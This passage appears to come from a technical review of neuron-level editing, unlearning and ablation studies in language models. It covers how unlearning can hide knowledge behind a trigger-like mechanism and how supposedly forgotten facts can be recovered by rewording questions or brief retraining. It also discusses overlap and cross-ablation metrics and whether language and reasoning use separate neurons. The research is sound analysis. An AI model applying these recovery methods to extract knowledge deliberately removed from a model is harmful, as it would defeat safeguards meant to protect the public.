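On these measures, SCALPEL's edits were far more selective than the eight alternatives tested. One alternative, for instance, impaired indirect object identification by adding noise to components picked out by a method called causal tracing. Accuracy on that task fell by 38 points, but perplexity rose to 104 and the average on the 24 tasks fell to 4%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of SCALPEL's advantage, because every alternative damaged the model with noise, while SCALPEL trained its change to avoid side effects.

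The average over 24 tasks is too coarse to show that reasoning survived. It includes logical reasoning and mathematical computation, but each task is only a twenty-fourth of it. If the model went from 50% to zero on mathematics and stayed the same on everything else, its average would fall by only 2.1 points. The results for common sense and analogical reasoning do not rule out a loss that large. The tasks also required only multiple-choice answers or brief completions, and the main experiments do not include GSM8K or any other test that requires long written solutions.

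The results also leave unclear how completely SCALPEL removed each ability. The accuracy test checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50%. The main results list only the size of each drop, and a 20-point drop from 90% would leave the model well above chance. The tests of these abilities also had only 20 to 40 questions each. On translation, SCALPEL reduced accuracy by 2 points more than the best alternative did, a difference of about one question.

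Fu and colleagues repeated the removal of common sense in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on common-sense tasks fell by 10 to 38 points, while the average on other tasks fell by at most 3. One of the six was a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which would be good to test on harder mathematics.

### When other abilities survive because little was removed

SCALPEL trains the probabilities of the model's answers, so it could succeed by blocking an ability just before the output instead of removing it. Many unlearning methods seem to do something like this. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They also examined how the hiding works.

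According to 凤凰网, the unlearning methods that look most successful on an ordinary multiple-choice test train the model to react to cybersecurity text as if to a trigger, which disrupts the computation that follows. Four others, including TAR, leave more of the computation alone. With these, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it in later ones. A group of neurons that are active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active after training, and hundreds of times as active with TAR.

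In models trained with two other unlearning methods, the researchers cancelled a single shift that unlearning had caused in the models' internal activity. The correct answer then ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Most of the missing knowledge must still have been in the weights, because cancelling a shift can't add facts.

Shone and Dunlap's work on individual facts suggests why real removal is harder. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. After they changed the neurons that helped the model recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American writer. Removing knowledge can therefore produce a new hallucination.

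If unlearning only hides knowledge, a good score on other abilities doesn't show that they depend on different neurons from that knowledge. Suppose a model scores 25% on cybersecurity questions after unlearning and its GSM8K score stays the same. These scores are consistent with a single dissociation, in which the edit destroyed the knowledge and spared reasoning, but also with an edit that installed a trigger responding only to cybersecurity text. Mathematics problems would never set off that trigger, and the neurons behind the knowledge would still work, so the GSM8K score would stay the same even if reasoning depended on exactly the same neurons.

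Reasoning that survives for this reason is still useful to someone who only wants a working model, but its survival doesn't show whether the two functions are separable. A trigger could also cause harm that GSM8K wouldn't detect. A harmless problem about network traffic or passwords might set it off, so the test set should include reasoning problems on topics close to the one removed.

Researchers therefore need to try to recover what an edit supposedly removed, for example by rewording the questions, before they interpret scores on other abilities. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which models appeared to have forgotten certain information on standard tests, but changed questions and strategic prompts could still recover some of it. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to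 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

Brief retraining is a more demanding test. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. An equivalent test for a trait such as agreeableness would be to retrain the edited model on a few agreeable answers and measure whether agreeableness returns in unrelated situations much faster than it develops in a model that never had it.

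### Removing skills from robot-control models

An edit can also hide a skill and still damage others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, studied models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their main model had ten skills, such as opening a drawer. To remove a skill, they trained a copy of the starting model on that skill alone and took the difference in weights, $\tau$, as a record of what the training had changed. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference from the model with all ten skills:

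$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta - \alpha\tau$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction nearly eliminated the target skill in five of the ten cases, and the other nine skills kept 58% of their original success rate on average. It failed to remove the target in three cases. In the remaining two, it removed the target but also ruined all the other skills.

Wang and colleagues tuned the strength $\alpha$ for the five skills they could remove selectively, then tested again from new starting positions. The robot never succeeded at the target skill in 20 attempts, so all five edits would have looked completely successful if only that skill had been tested. But the other skills kept 52% of their success on average, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another, and four of the five edits reduced the success rate of at least one unrelated skill to zero.

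Stronger edits did more damage to other skills. Edit strengths of $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 1$ both removed the drawer skill completely, but success at three other skills averaged about 75% at the lower strength and 38% at the higher one. At $\alpha = 1.5$, success at every skill in the model fell to zero.

Comparing the directions in which two skills changed a model's weights does not reliably predict how much removing one skill will damage the other. Wang and colleagues compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.013 and 0.014 in each of four groups of tasks, so the changes were almost perpendicular in every group. Yet average success at the other skills after an edit ranged from 6% to 62% between groups, though the highest figure is somewhat inflated because it includes edits that failed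 to remove their target. Perpendicular weight changes can still interfere because the computation in one layer feeds into the next.

A measure similar to perplexity, the model's error in predicting single correct actions, also failed to predict the damage. One edit that ruined the robot's behaviour raised this error less than another edit that was selective. Small errors compound as the robot acts, because each movement changes the next camera image. They can compound in a chain of thought too, because each step builds on the earlier ones.

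Removing several skills at once did more damage than removing one, as with sequences of factual edits. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two skills together, the success rate on the skills they meant to keep fell to 10%. With three or more, it fell to zero, even though they had reduced the strength of the subtraction to compensate.

Training a model to lose one skill while also training it on examples of the skills to keep gave mixed results. In the test that removed the drawer skill, the unedited model succeeded at the nine other skills 93% of the time, and subtracting the drawer skill lowered that rate to 74%. One method that trained against the drawer skill and included examples of the others had a success rate of 88%, but a similar method had only 66%. Training against the drawer skill without those examples reduced success on all nine to zero.

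Despite this damage, the subtraction may not have erased the drawer skill. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill still had no successes after the same training. The test covered one skill in one training run, but the difference is large. Damage to other abilities therefore doesn't prove that an edit removed its target.

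## How are neurons shared between two functions identified?

Zheng and colleagues suspect that their extraversion and neuroticism edits lowered GSM8K scores because those traits share neurons with reasoning. To test this, researchers can rank all of a model's neurons by their importance to each function, using a method such as attribution patching. They take the top fraction of each ranking, say 1%, and count the neurons that appear on both lists. Then they ablate the neurons on both lists, and separately those on only one list, and measure both functions each time. They also ablate random sets of neurons of the same size as controls.

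The cut-off is necessary because almost every neuron affects almost everything a little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *LANCET* that some sharing is unavoidable. Let $f_i$ be how sharply one kind of error changes with neuron $i$'s activation, and $h_i$ the same for another kind of error. If no neuron affected both, every product $f_i h_i$ would be zero, and so would their sum. In a real model the sum is almost never exactly zero, so at least one neuron must affect both. But this argument holds even if only one neuron is shared and its effects are tiny, so it is more useful to ask whether the same neurons have large effects on both kinds of error.

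### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of four neurons have two in common, they contain six different neurons, so $J = 2/6$, or 33%, even though half of each list is shared.

In a large model, a low percentage overlap can still be far above chance. If two lists of 1,000 neurons were drawn at random from a model with 1,000,000, each neuron would have a one-in-a-million chance of being on both. We would therefore expect about one shared neuron, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05%. An overlap of 3% would mean about 58 shared neurons, because $58/(2{,}000 - 58) \approx 0.03$. Two random lists would share six or more neurons in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries.

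Chance overlap grows quickly as the lists get longer:

| Neurons on each list | Share of the model | Shared by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 5.3% |
| 300,000 | 30% | 90,000 | 17.6% |

An overlap of 5% would therefore be striking for lists of 1,000 and unremarkable for lists of 100,000.

The cut-off can also change the measured overlap even when none of the overlap is due to chance. Suppose each function's ranking starts with 1,000 neurons that only it uses, followed by 1,000 that both functions use. The top 1,000 neurons for each function would not overlap, while the top 2,000 would overlap by 33%. If the shared neurons came first instead, the overlap would be 100% for the top 1,000 and 33% for the top 2,000. Reporting the overlap at several cut-offs, each with the level expected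 by chance, is safer.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on which layers the neurons are in. If the million neurons were spread over 50 layers and both lists came entirely from one layer of 20,000, they would share about 50 neurons by chance, almost as many as the 58 that seemed far above chance. A fair control draws random neurons from each layer in the same proportions as the real lists.

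This correction made a large difference in a study of reward models, which score possible answers and so guide the training of chat models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers, or both. For each aim, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. Random lists of that length would overlap by about 5% if the neurons could come from anywhere, but by about 30% when drawn from the same layers as the real ones. The helpful and harmless lists overlapped by about 50%. (They also put the shared neurons at under 5% of all neurons. With a 10% cut-off, that implies a Jaccard overlap below 33%, so the 50% may really be the share of each list.)

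Even an overlap well above the layer-matched level could come from neurons that were already very active on all text in the pretrained model. The helpful and harmless models both began as copies of that model, so such neurons would probably appear on both lists whatever their function.

### Testing what the shared neurons do

A neuron on both lists can still matter much more to one function than to the other. Researchers check this with a cross-ablation matrix. Each row is a group of neurons they switch off, each column is a task they then test, and each cell gives the resulting loss. If two tasks depend on separate neurons, the large losses lie on the diagonal, where the neurons match the task.

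Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, built such matrices for two 7-billion-parameter models that take both images and text. The four tasks were answering questions about a photograph, reading text in it, writing a caption, and picking out the matching caption. For each task, they disrupted the most important attention heads and listed the 1% of neurons whose contribution to the correct answer fell most. They then sorted the neurons into 15 groups by which of the four lists they appeared on, and found that most appeared on only one.

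The table shows six rows for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5. Each figure is the percentage of the original score lost, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Neurons switched off | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the question list only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| On the reading list only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| On the caption list only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
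| On the matching list only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| On all four lists | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

The first four rows have a clear diagonal. Switching off the neurons on all four lists had rather little effect, though there were few of them. The largest losses came from switching off neurons shared by particular combinations of tasks. Switching off those shared by question answering and caption matching lowered the question-answering score by 10.7%, while switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

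Other groups of neurons were on two tasks' lists even though the tasks did not both depend on them. Switching off the neurons on both the question list and the reading list caused a 9.8% loss in reading but only a 1.3% loss in questions. Switching off those on both the caption list and the matching list slightly improved both tasks.

Which neurons count as shared also depends on the test material. With the original photographs, removing the neurons that captioning shared with both reading and question answering reduced captioning performance by 14.3%, more than removing any other group. When Wang, Hu and Jiang painted over any writing in the pictures, that loss fell to 4.4%, and the largest loss, 11.0%, came from removing the neurons shared only with question answering. The reading neurons had mattered because the pictures contained text. Similarly, a search for reasoning neurons that used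 only word problems about money might find neurons for money.

The losses from separate groups can't be added up as though each group contributed a fixed amount. In the other model, a version of Qwen, switching off the eight groups on the question list one at a time caused losses totaling 64%, but switching them off together caused a loss of only 36.5%.

### Can one task's neurons perform another task?

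Ablation shows whether task B needs the neurons found for task A. Cross-task faithfulness is the reverse test, of whether A's neurons are enough for B. Researchers keep the circuit for A, meaning the set of components that they think carries out task A, ablate everything else, and test the model on B. With $M_B$ for the score on task B, the measure is

$$F_{A \to B} = \frac{M_B(\text{circuit for } A) - M_B(\text{all ablated})}{M_B(\text{whole model}) - M_B(\text{all ablated})}$$

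If the whole model scores 80% on B, the fully ablated model scores 20%, and A's circuit alone scores 65%, then $F_{A \to B} = 45/60$, or 75%.

This measure can reveal a connection that overlap misses. Suppose a model has two sets of neurons that can each do multiplication, and a search happens to pick one set for word problems and the other for algebra. The Jaccard overlap is zero, but each circuit may be able to do both tasks. The measure can also suggest a connection that doesn't exist, because a circuit that contains most of the model will do well on almost anything. A high score therefore means little unless the circuit is small. B's own circuit, at the same size, is a baseline for comparison. As explained earlier, the result also depends on what replaces the ablated activations.

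### Neurons that help one function and hinder another

Two functions can use the same neurons in conflicting ways. In reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed the neurons that were on both the helpful and harmless lists. Accuracy fell by 10.0 points on tests of harmlessness and 4.4 points on tests of helpfulness. Zeroing the neurons on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on either type of test. The comparison did not include zeroing randomly chosen neurons, and zeroing the shared neurons may do more damage partly because they are more active.

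They then copied activations into the shared neurons, first from a model trained on only one aim and then from a model trained on only the other. They scored each test +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two aims do seem to conflict in the shared neurons. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, too close to zero to show a conflict.

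Another of their results is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. When they removed the helpfulness neurons from the helpful-only model, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tests, which could suggest that those neurons had been suppressing harmlessness. But this model started far below chance on many harmlessness tests. On one set of requests it should have refused, it preferred the refusal only 11.5% of the time, and ablation raised this to 27.5%. On requests it should have answered, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 70.1%. Both scores moved towards 50%, as they would if the model were choosing more randomly. A gain in a cross-ablation matrix is therefore most convincing when the score starts above chance.

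Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, show mathematically how successful training could produce a real conflict. Their toy model has three attention heads and two tasks. One input is irrelevant to task A, so the model should give it a weight of 0, but task B requires a weight of $a$. If the model gives it the weight $w$, the errors that this input causes are

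$$E_A = w^2, \qquad E_B = (w - a)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise $w = a/2$. With $a = 2$, the weight is 1 and each task has an error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, from small random starting weights, training concentrates each input in a single head, chosen at random. Two other inputs are each useful to one task. The chance that neither shares a head with the disputed input is $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. In that case, deleting the disputed input's head sets $w$ to 0, which lowers task A's error from 1 to 0 and raises task B's from 1 to 4.

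That trade-off is a theorem about the toy model. The experiments on real language models measured only the benefit. They removed up to three attention heads from each of three models with about 3 billion parameters, choosing the heads on one set of questions and testing on another. Scores rose for all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Each removal was tested on the task it was meant to help, so the experiments don't show whether other tasks suffered.

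### Leaving shared neurons out of an edit

If shared neurons cause the collateral damage, one remedy is to find them and leave them unedited. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, provide some evidence that doing so can make edits more selective. They studied four multiple-choice tasks: recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and common-sense reasoning. For each task, they listed 100 neurons that helped and 100 that hindered. They called a neuron common if it was on the "helped" list for more than one task, or on the "hindered" list for more than one task.

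Researchers intervened on 100 neurons shared between tasks in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, silencing those that helped and doubling the activations of those that hindered. Accuracy fell by between 32% and 47% of its original value on every task, including common-sense reasoning. When they excluded the shared neurons, intervening on the remaining neurons for a task mainly affected that task. But they identified the neurons from only five examples per task, and none of the tasks required a long written solution.

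*LANCET* applies the same idea to hallucination. Wang, Li and colleagues look for neurons that influence the output more when the model is hallucinating. They set aside any that are also important for a test of discourse reasoning, which involves working out how statements in a text relate to each other, and suppress the rest.

*LANCET* compares its method with an earlier one, TruthX, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. TruthX raised a score for truthful and informative answers from 57.6 to 63.6 but cut the discourse score from 17.4 to 5.8. LANCET's method raised both, to 67.8 and 27.6. The discourse score multiplies three parts, and almost all of TruthX's loss came from robustness to counterfactual questions, which fell from 27.1 to 9.6. The other two parts barely changed, so reasoning in general did not fall by two-thirds as the discourse score did.

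*LANCET*'s own discourse result should be treated with some caution because it comes from the same benchmark the researchers used to choose which neurons to protect. The method also suppresses neurons by different amounts depending on how hallucinations seem to spread between them, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sparing shared neurons. GSM8K, which wasn't used to choose the neurons, would be a better test of multi-step reasoning.

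If a trait depends mostly on neurons that are also needed for reasoning, an edit that leaves them out will be too weak to remove the trait.

### Neurons on which almost everything depends

Some neurons matter to every function because the model stops working without them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masked the most active neurons in LLaVA-1.5 one at a time while it described photographs. Masking five of the roughly 352,000 neurons in its language model made it produce only end-of-text markers. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to more than 8,000. The same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, and the collapse also occurred on text without images. Masking random sets of five had a negligible effect.

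(They also report a collapse after masking only four "neurons", but those are positions in the MLP's output vector, not hidden neurons.)

InstructBLIP, another model of about the same size, was less fragile. It collapsed only after they had masked between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. Some of this difference may come from the ranking method, since they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation combined with a gradient.

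These critical neurons can easily be mistaken for neurons shared specifically by the two functions. Any ranking of neurons by how much ablating them lowers a score would put them near the top for agreeableness, arithmetic and everything else. Ablating them would lower both scores and seem to confirm that the trait and the ability are linked. Adding a column for an easy, unrelated task to the cross-ablation matrix would reveal the mistake.

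A neuron can appear on every list without being critical. In LLaVA, switching off the neurons on all four of Wang, Hu and Jiang's lists lowered performance by at most 3.9% on any task.

### Parameters for theory of mind

Subtracting one function's list of neurons from another's is supposed to leave only the neurons specific to the second function. A study by Yuheng Wu, Wentao Guo and colleagues suggests how this can fail, though it examined individual weights rather than neurons. It appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence in August 2025, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the universities involved. The researchers were looking for the source of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In a typical test, a character puts an object in one place and doesn't see someone move it. The model has to predict that the character will look in the original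 place.

*Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) describes how researchers measured how sensitive a model's performance on stories that test social reasoning was to each weight. They did the same for ordinary text and excluded the weights that mattered for it. Altering the remaining weights, as few as 0.001% of the total (about 70,000 in a model with 7 billion), substantially reduced performance on the stories in several models. Altering an equal number of random weights had almost no effect.

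The models also became worse at locating information in a longer text, which weakens what most studies of this kind would count as good evidence for weights specialised in social reasoning. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the weights affect language understanding as well.

The researchers traced the damage to how these models track word order. Many transformers use rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of a token's vector at different frequencies, by amounts that depend on the token's position. The altered weights corresponded to the frequencies the models relied on most. The models also normally direct much of their attention to the first token, which acts as a stable anchor. After the change, attention scattered to irrelevant tokens such as punctuation. A model from another family, which encodes position differently, had no comparable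 set of weights.

The subtraction spared weights that were important for ordinary text, but it couldn't spare those for a function that the comparison text hardly tested. Predicting the next word of an ordinary passage may seldom require a model to find a particular detail far back in the text. A false-belief story does require this, as does a long mathematical solution, where the model has to return to numbers it wrote hundreds of tokens earlier. Sparing the neurons that matter for ordinary text therefore has the same weakness as AlphaEdit, which protects only what its sample covers.

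## Do language and reasoning use separate neurons?

If a trait and reasoning depend on different neurons, it should be possible to remove the trait without harming reasoning. Researchers have mostly looked for this separation between language and reasoning, not between traits and reasoning. The idea comes from the human brain. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports that people with severe language impairments can still reason logically. There is less reason to expect the same separation in language models, because they both receive problems and write out their reasoning as text.

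### Sentences and non-words

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity when people read sentences with activity when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same test, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words from the brain studies. For each unit they computed a t-value, which compares the two average activations with the variation around them:

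$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + \sigma^2_{\text{non-words}}/240}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a spread of 4 in each group, has a t-value of about 5.5.

Each of these units is a single dimension of the residual stream after a layer, not a hidden MLP neuron. Its value is the sum of what all the earlier parts of the model have added to that dimension. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units, 4,096 for each of its 32 layers.

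AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values in ten models. The average score on three sets of language tests fell from 73.3% to 44.8%, but only to 70.9% when they zeroed random units instead. On one test, which asks for the more acceptable of two sentences, a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell from 84.8% to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones, but the damage may not be specific to language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues asked the edited Mistral model to continue "The quick brown fox", it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". A model in that state is unlikely to solve word problems. They acknowledge that without these units a model can't do any task presented in words, so the experiment doesn't separate language from reasoning.

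They also looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social-reasoning units by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed signs of specialised reasoning units, and only four showed signs of specialised social-reasoning units.

Several of these models had little mathematical ability to lose. The mathematics test had four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. One of the three models with apparent reasoning units scored only 29.4% before the edit. The clearest case of apparent reasoning units was Phi-3.5-Mini, which fell from 40.3% to 32.1% without them but scored 41.6% without random units. Qwen2.5-7B, a much stronger model at 58.5%, did slightly worse without random units (55.9%) than without its supposed reasoning units (56.4%).

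### Language units or units that everything needs?

Hanna and colleagues think the method could explain the language results. Besides their general objection to zeroing, they point out that some units have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Just storing these values less precisely can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick out such units, and zeroing them would damage language along with all the model's other abilities.

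Using the t-value partly addresses this objection, because making all of a unit's activations 20 times as large leaves its t-value unchanged. But it doesn't exclude these outliers, and random controls would rarely contain them. If a model had 50 critical units among 131,072, a random 1% would include 0.5 of them on average. Gemma-2B's random sets may have included some. Zeroing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its average score by 0.8 points, but zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5.

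### Little overlap, even among language tasks

In their own study, Hanna and colleagues replaced activations with those from a contrasting prompt instead of zeroing them. They examined five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five "formal" tasks and five "functional" tasks. Formal tasks require getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as tracking which box holds an apple or naming a country's capital.

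For each task, they found the smallest circuit of connections between components that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of all connections, depending on the task. They then compared the circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness, the share of performance on one task that another task's circuit preserves.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
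|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 15% | 11% |
| Two functional tasks | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on direction |

The circuits for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for functional tasks. If these models had a single language network, the difference should be much larger. Some closely related tasks did share more, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, whose circuits overlapped by 43%.

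Wording alone can't explain why the circuits for functional tasks overlap with those for formal tasks. In one model, the researchers also tested arithmetic written in symbols and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks still overlapped with those for formal tasks by 9% on average.

Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of task better. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. However, cross-task faithfulness of 11% is low in absolute terms, and means that the circuit for one grammatical task usually can't do most of another.

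Every circuit included every MLP, so any separation between language and reasoning in the MLPs has to be among their individual neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis on smaller units and again found low overlap between all tasks, with a clearer grouping by faithfulness. But those units were positions in each component's output vector, not hidden neurons.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also finds only partial specialisation. It finds that models lack the highly localised specialisation of some brains, and compares them to the brains of birds and small mammals, where skills are more widely distributed.

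### Deleting mathematical ability

Better evidence for separation comes from Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, who tried to delete a model's mathematical ability while leaving its general language ability alone. They edited individual weights, each of which multiplies one input to a neuron or other unit. They scored a weight by its size times the size of that input over a text:

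$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s weight on input $j$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the length of the vector of values that input $j$ takes.

They scored every weight in the attention and MLP blocks once on GSM8K problems and once on general text, taken from either MMLU or a reading-comprehension test called RACE. In each layer, they listed the top $K$% of weights for each kind of text. They then filtered out any mathematics weight that was also on the general list:

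$$T_{\text{math}} = \text{Top}K_{\text{math}} \setminus \text{Top}K_{\text{general}}$$

Suppose a weight needs a score above 1.5 to go on either list. A weight of 0.5 whose input has length 4 on both kinds of text scores 2 on both, so the filter takes it off the list for deletion. A weight of 0.2 whose input has length 8 on mathematics and 1 on general text scores 1.6 and 0.2, so it stays on the list.

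In all five models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, setting the top mathematics weights to zero without the filter destroyed both mathematical and general ability. With the filter, the models lost nearly all their ability on GSM8K, while their RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues deleted an equal number of random weights.

A test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model started from the 15% of weights in each layer that scored highest on mathematics. Removing those that also scored highly on general text left 1.84% of the model's weights when the general text was RACE, and 1.51% when it was MMLU. Well over four-fifths of the weights that scored highest on mathematics therefore also scored highly on general text. The remaining weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. With at least 100 examples of each kind of text, two different samples gave lists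 of weights that were about 95% the same.

Multiplying the filtered weights by 1.1 (or 1.01 in the largest model) raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4–17%. These gains are less certain than the losses, because the tests used only 200 GSM8K questions and Christ and colleagues reported the best of several settings.

The tests of general ability didn't require long written answers, so they may have missed some damage. But deletion also hurt performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, so the difference in format can't explain the whole result.

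Mathematics and language could use the same neurons even if they depend on different weights. Each MLP neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model has about 6,000 weights, so a typical neuron would lose roughly a hundred if the deletions were spread evenly. If they do share neurons, editing weights could separate the two functions even if switching off neurons couldn't.

Researchers removing a trait could use the same filter to spare weights that matter for GSM8K. But Christ and colleagues studied only mathematics, so it is unknown how much of a trait such an edit would remove.

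They also tried LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active on each kind of text, and its results varied widely between models. Work on neurons for particular languages, such as French or Chinese, has found a similar problem. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites evidence that intervening on the neurons LAPE chose for a language had almost no effect specific to that language. *CRANE* (2026) instead chooses neurons by their effect on the output, and finds that the neurons chosen for a language matter most for that language but still contribute to others.

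### Forty-six tasks in larger models

The strongest evidence for separate neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues' *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, far larger than those in the earlier studies, and ranked hidden MLP neurons, the kind that NPTI and DPN-LE edit.

The researchers chose 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. The language tasks covered grammar and word meanings. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program prints. Physical reasoning included judging whether an object floats or sinks, and social reasoning included working out how someone feels after a classmate praises or shames them.

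Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They then tested the model on a different task, replacing the activation of each neuron on the first task's list with its activation from the other version of the problem. In the table, "own domain" means other tasks in the same domain, and losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

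| Source of the neurons | Overlap, own domain | Overlap, other domains | Loss, own domain | Loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (8 tasks) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.46 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| **All pairs of tasks** | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

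Different domains had largely different neurons, though these lay mostly in the same middle and late layers. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between their neurons, the groups closely matched the four domains.

Language is especially clearly separated from the other domains. Editing the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, and editing the other domains' neurons lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation, at least for the grammar and word-meaning tasks that Han and colleagues used.

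The average loss of 25.9 points overstates how distinct the domains other than formal reasoning are, because formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the loss on its own tasks did not differ significantly from the loss on other tasks (p = 0.074).

The 3.0% overlap between domains is also far more than lists this short would share if their neurons were chosen at random from the whole model. Part of the excess must occur because the lists are concentrated in the same layers, but Han and colleagues did not compare the overlap with that of random neurons from those layers.

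### Other kinds of ablation

Swapping in activations from the other version of a problem could make language and arithmetic look more separate than they are. "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same structure, so a neuron that helps the model read an equation probably has nearly the same activation on both. Swapping its activation would change almost nothing, even if arithmetic depended on the neuron. Attribution patching would also miss it, because that method multiplies the neuron's effect by the difference between the two activations.

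Zeroing a neuron or replacing its activation with an average over ordinary text avoids this problem. Han and colleagues tried both on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell gives the loss in percentage points, first on the neurons' own domain and then on other domains.

| Source of the neurons | Swapped in | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
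| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

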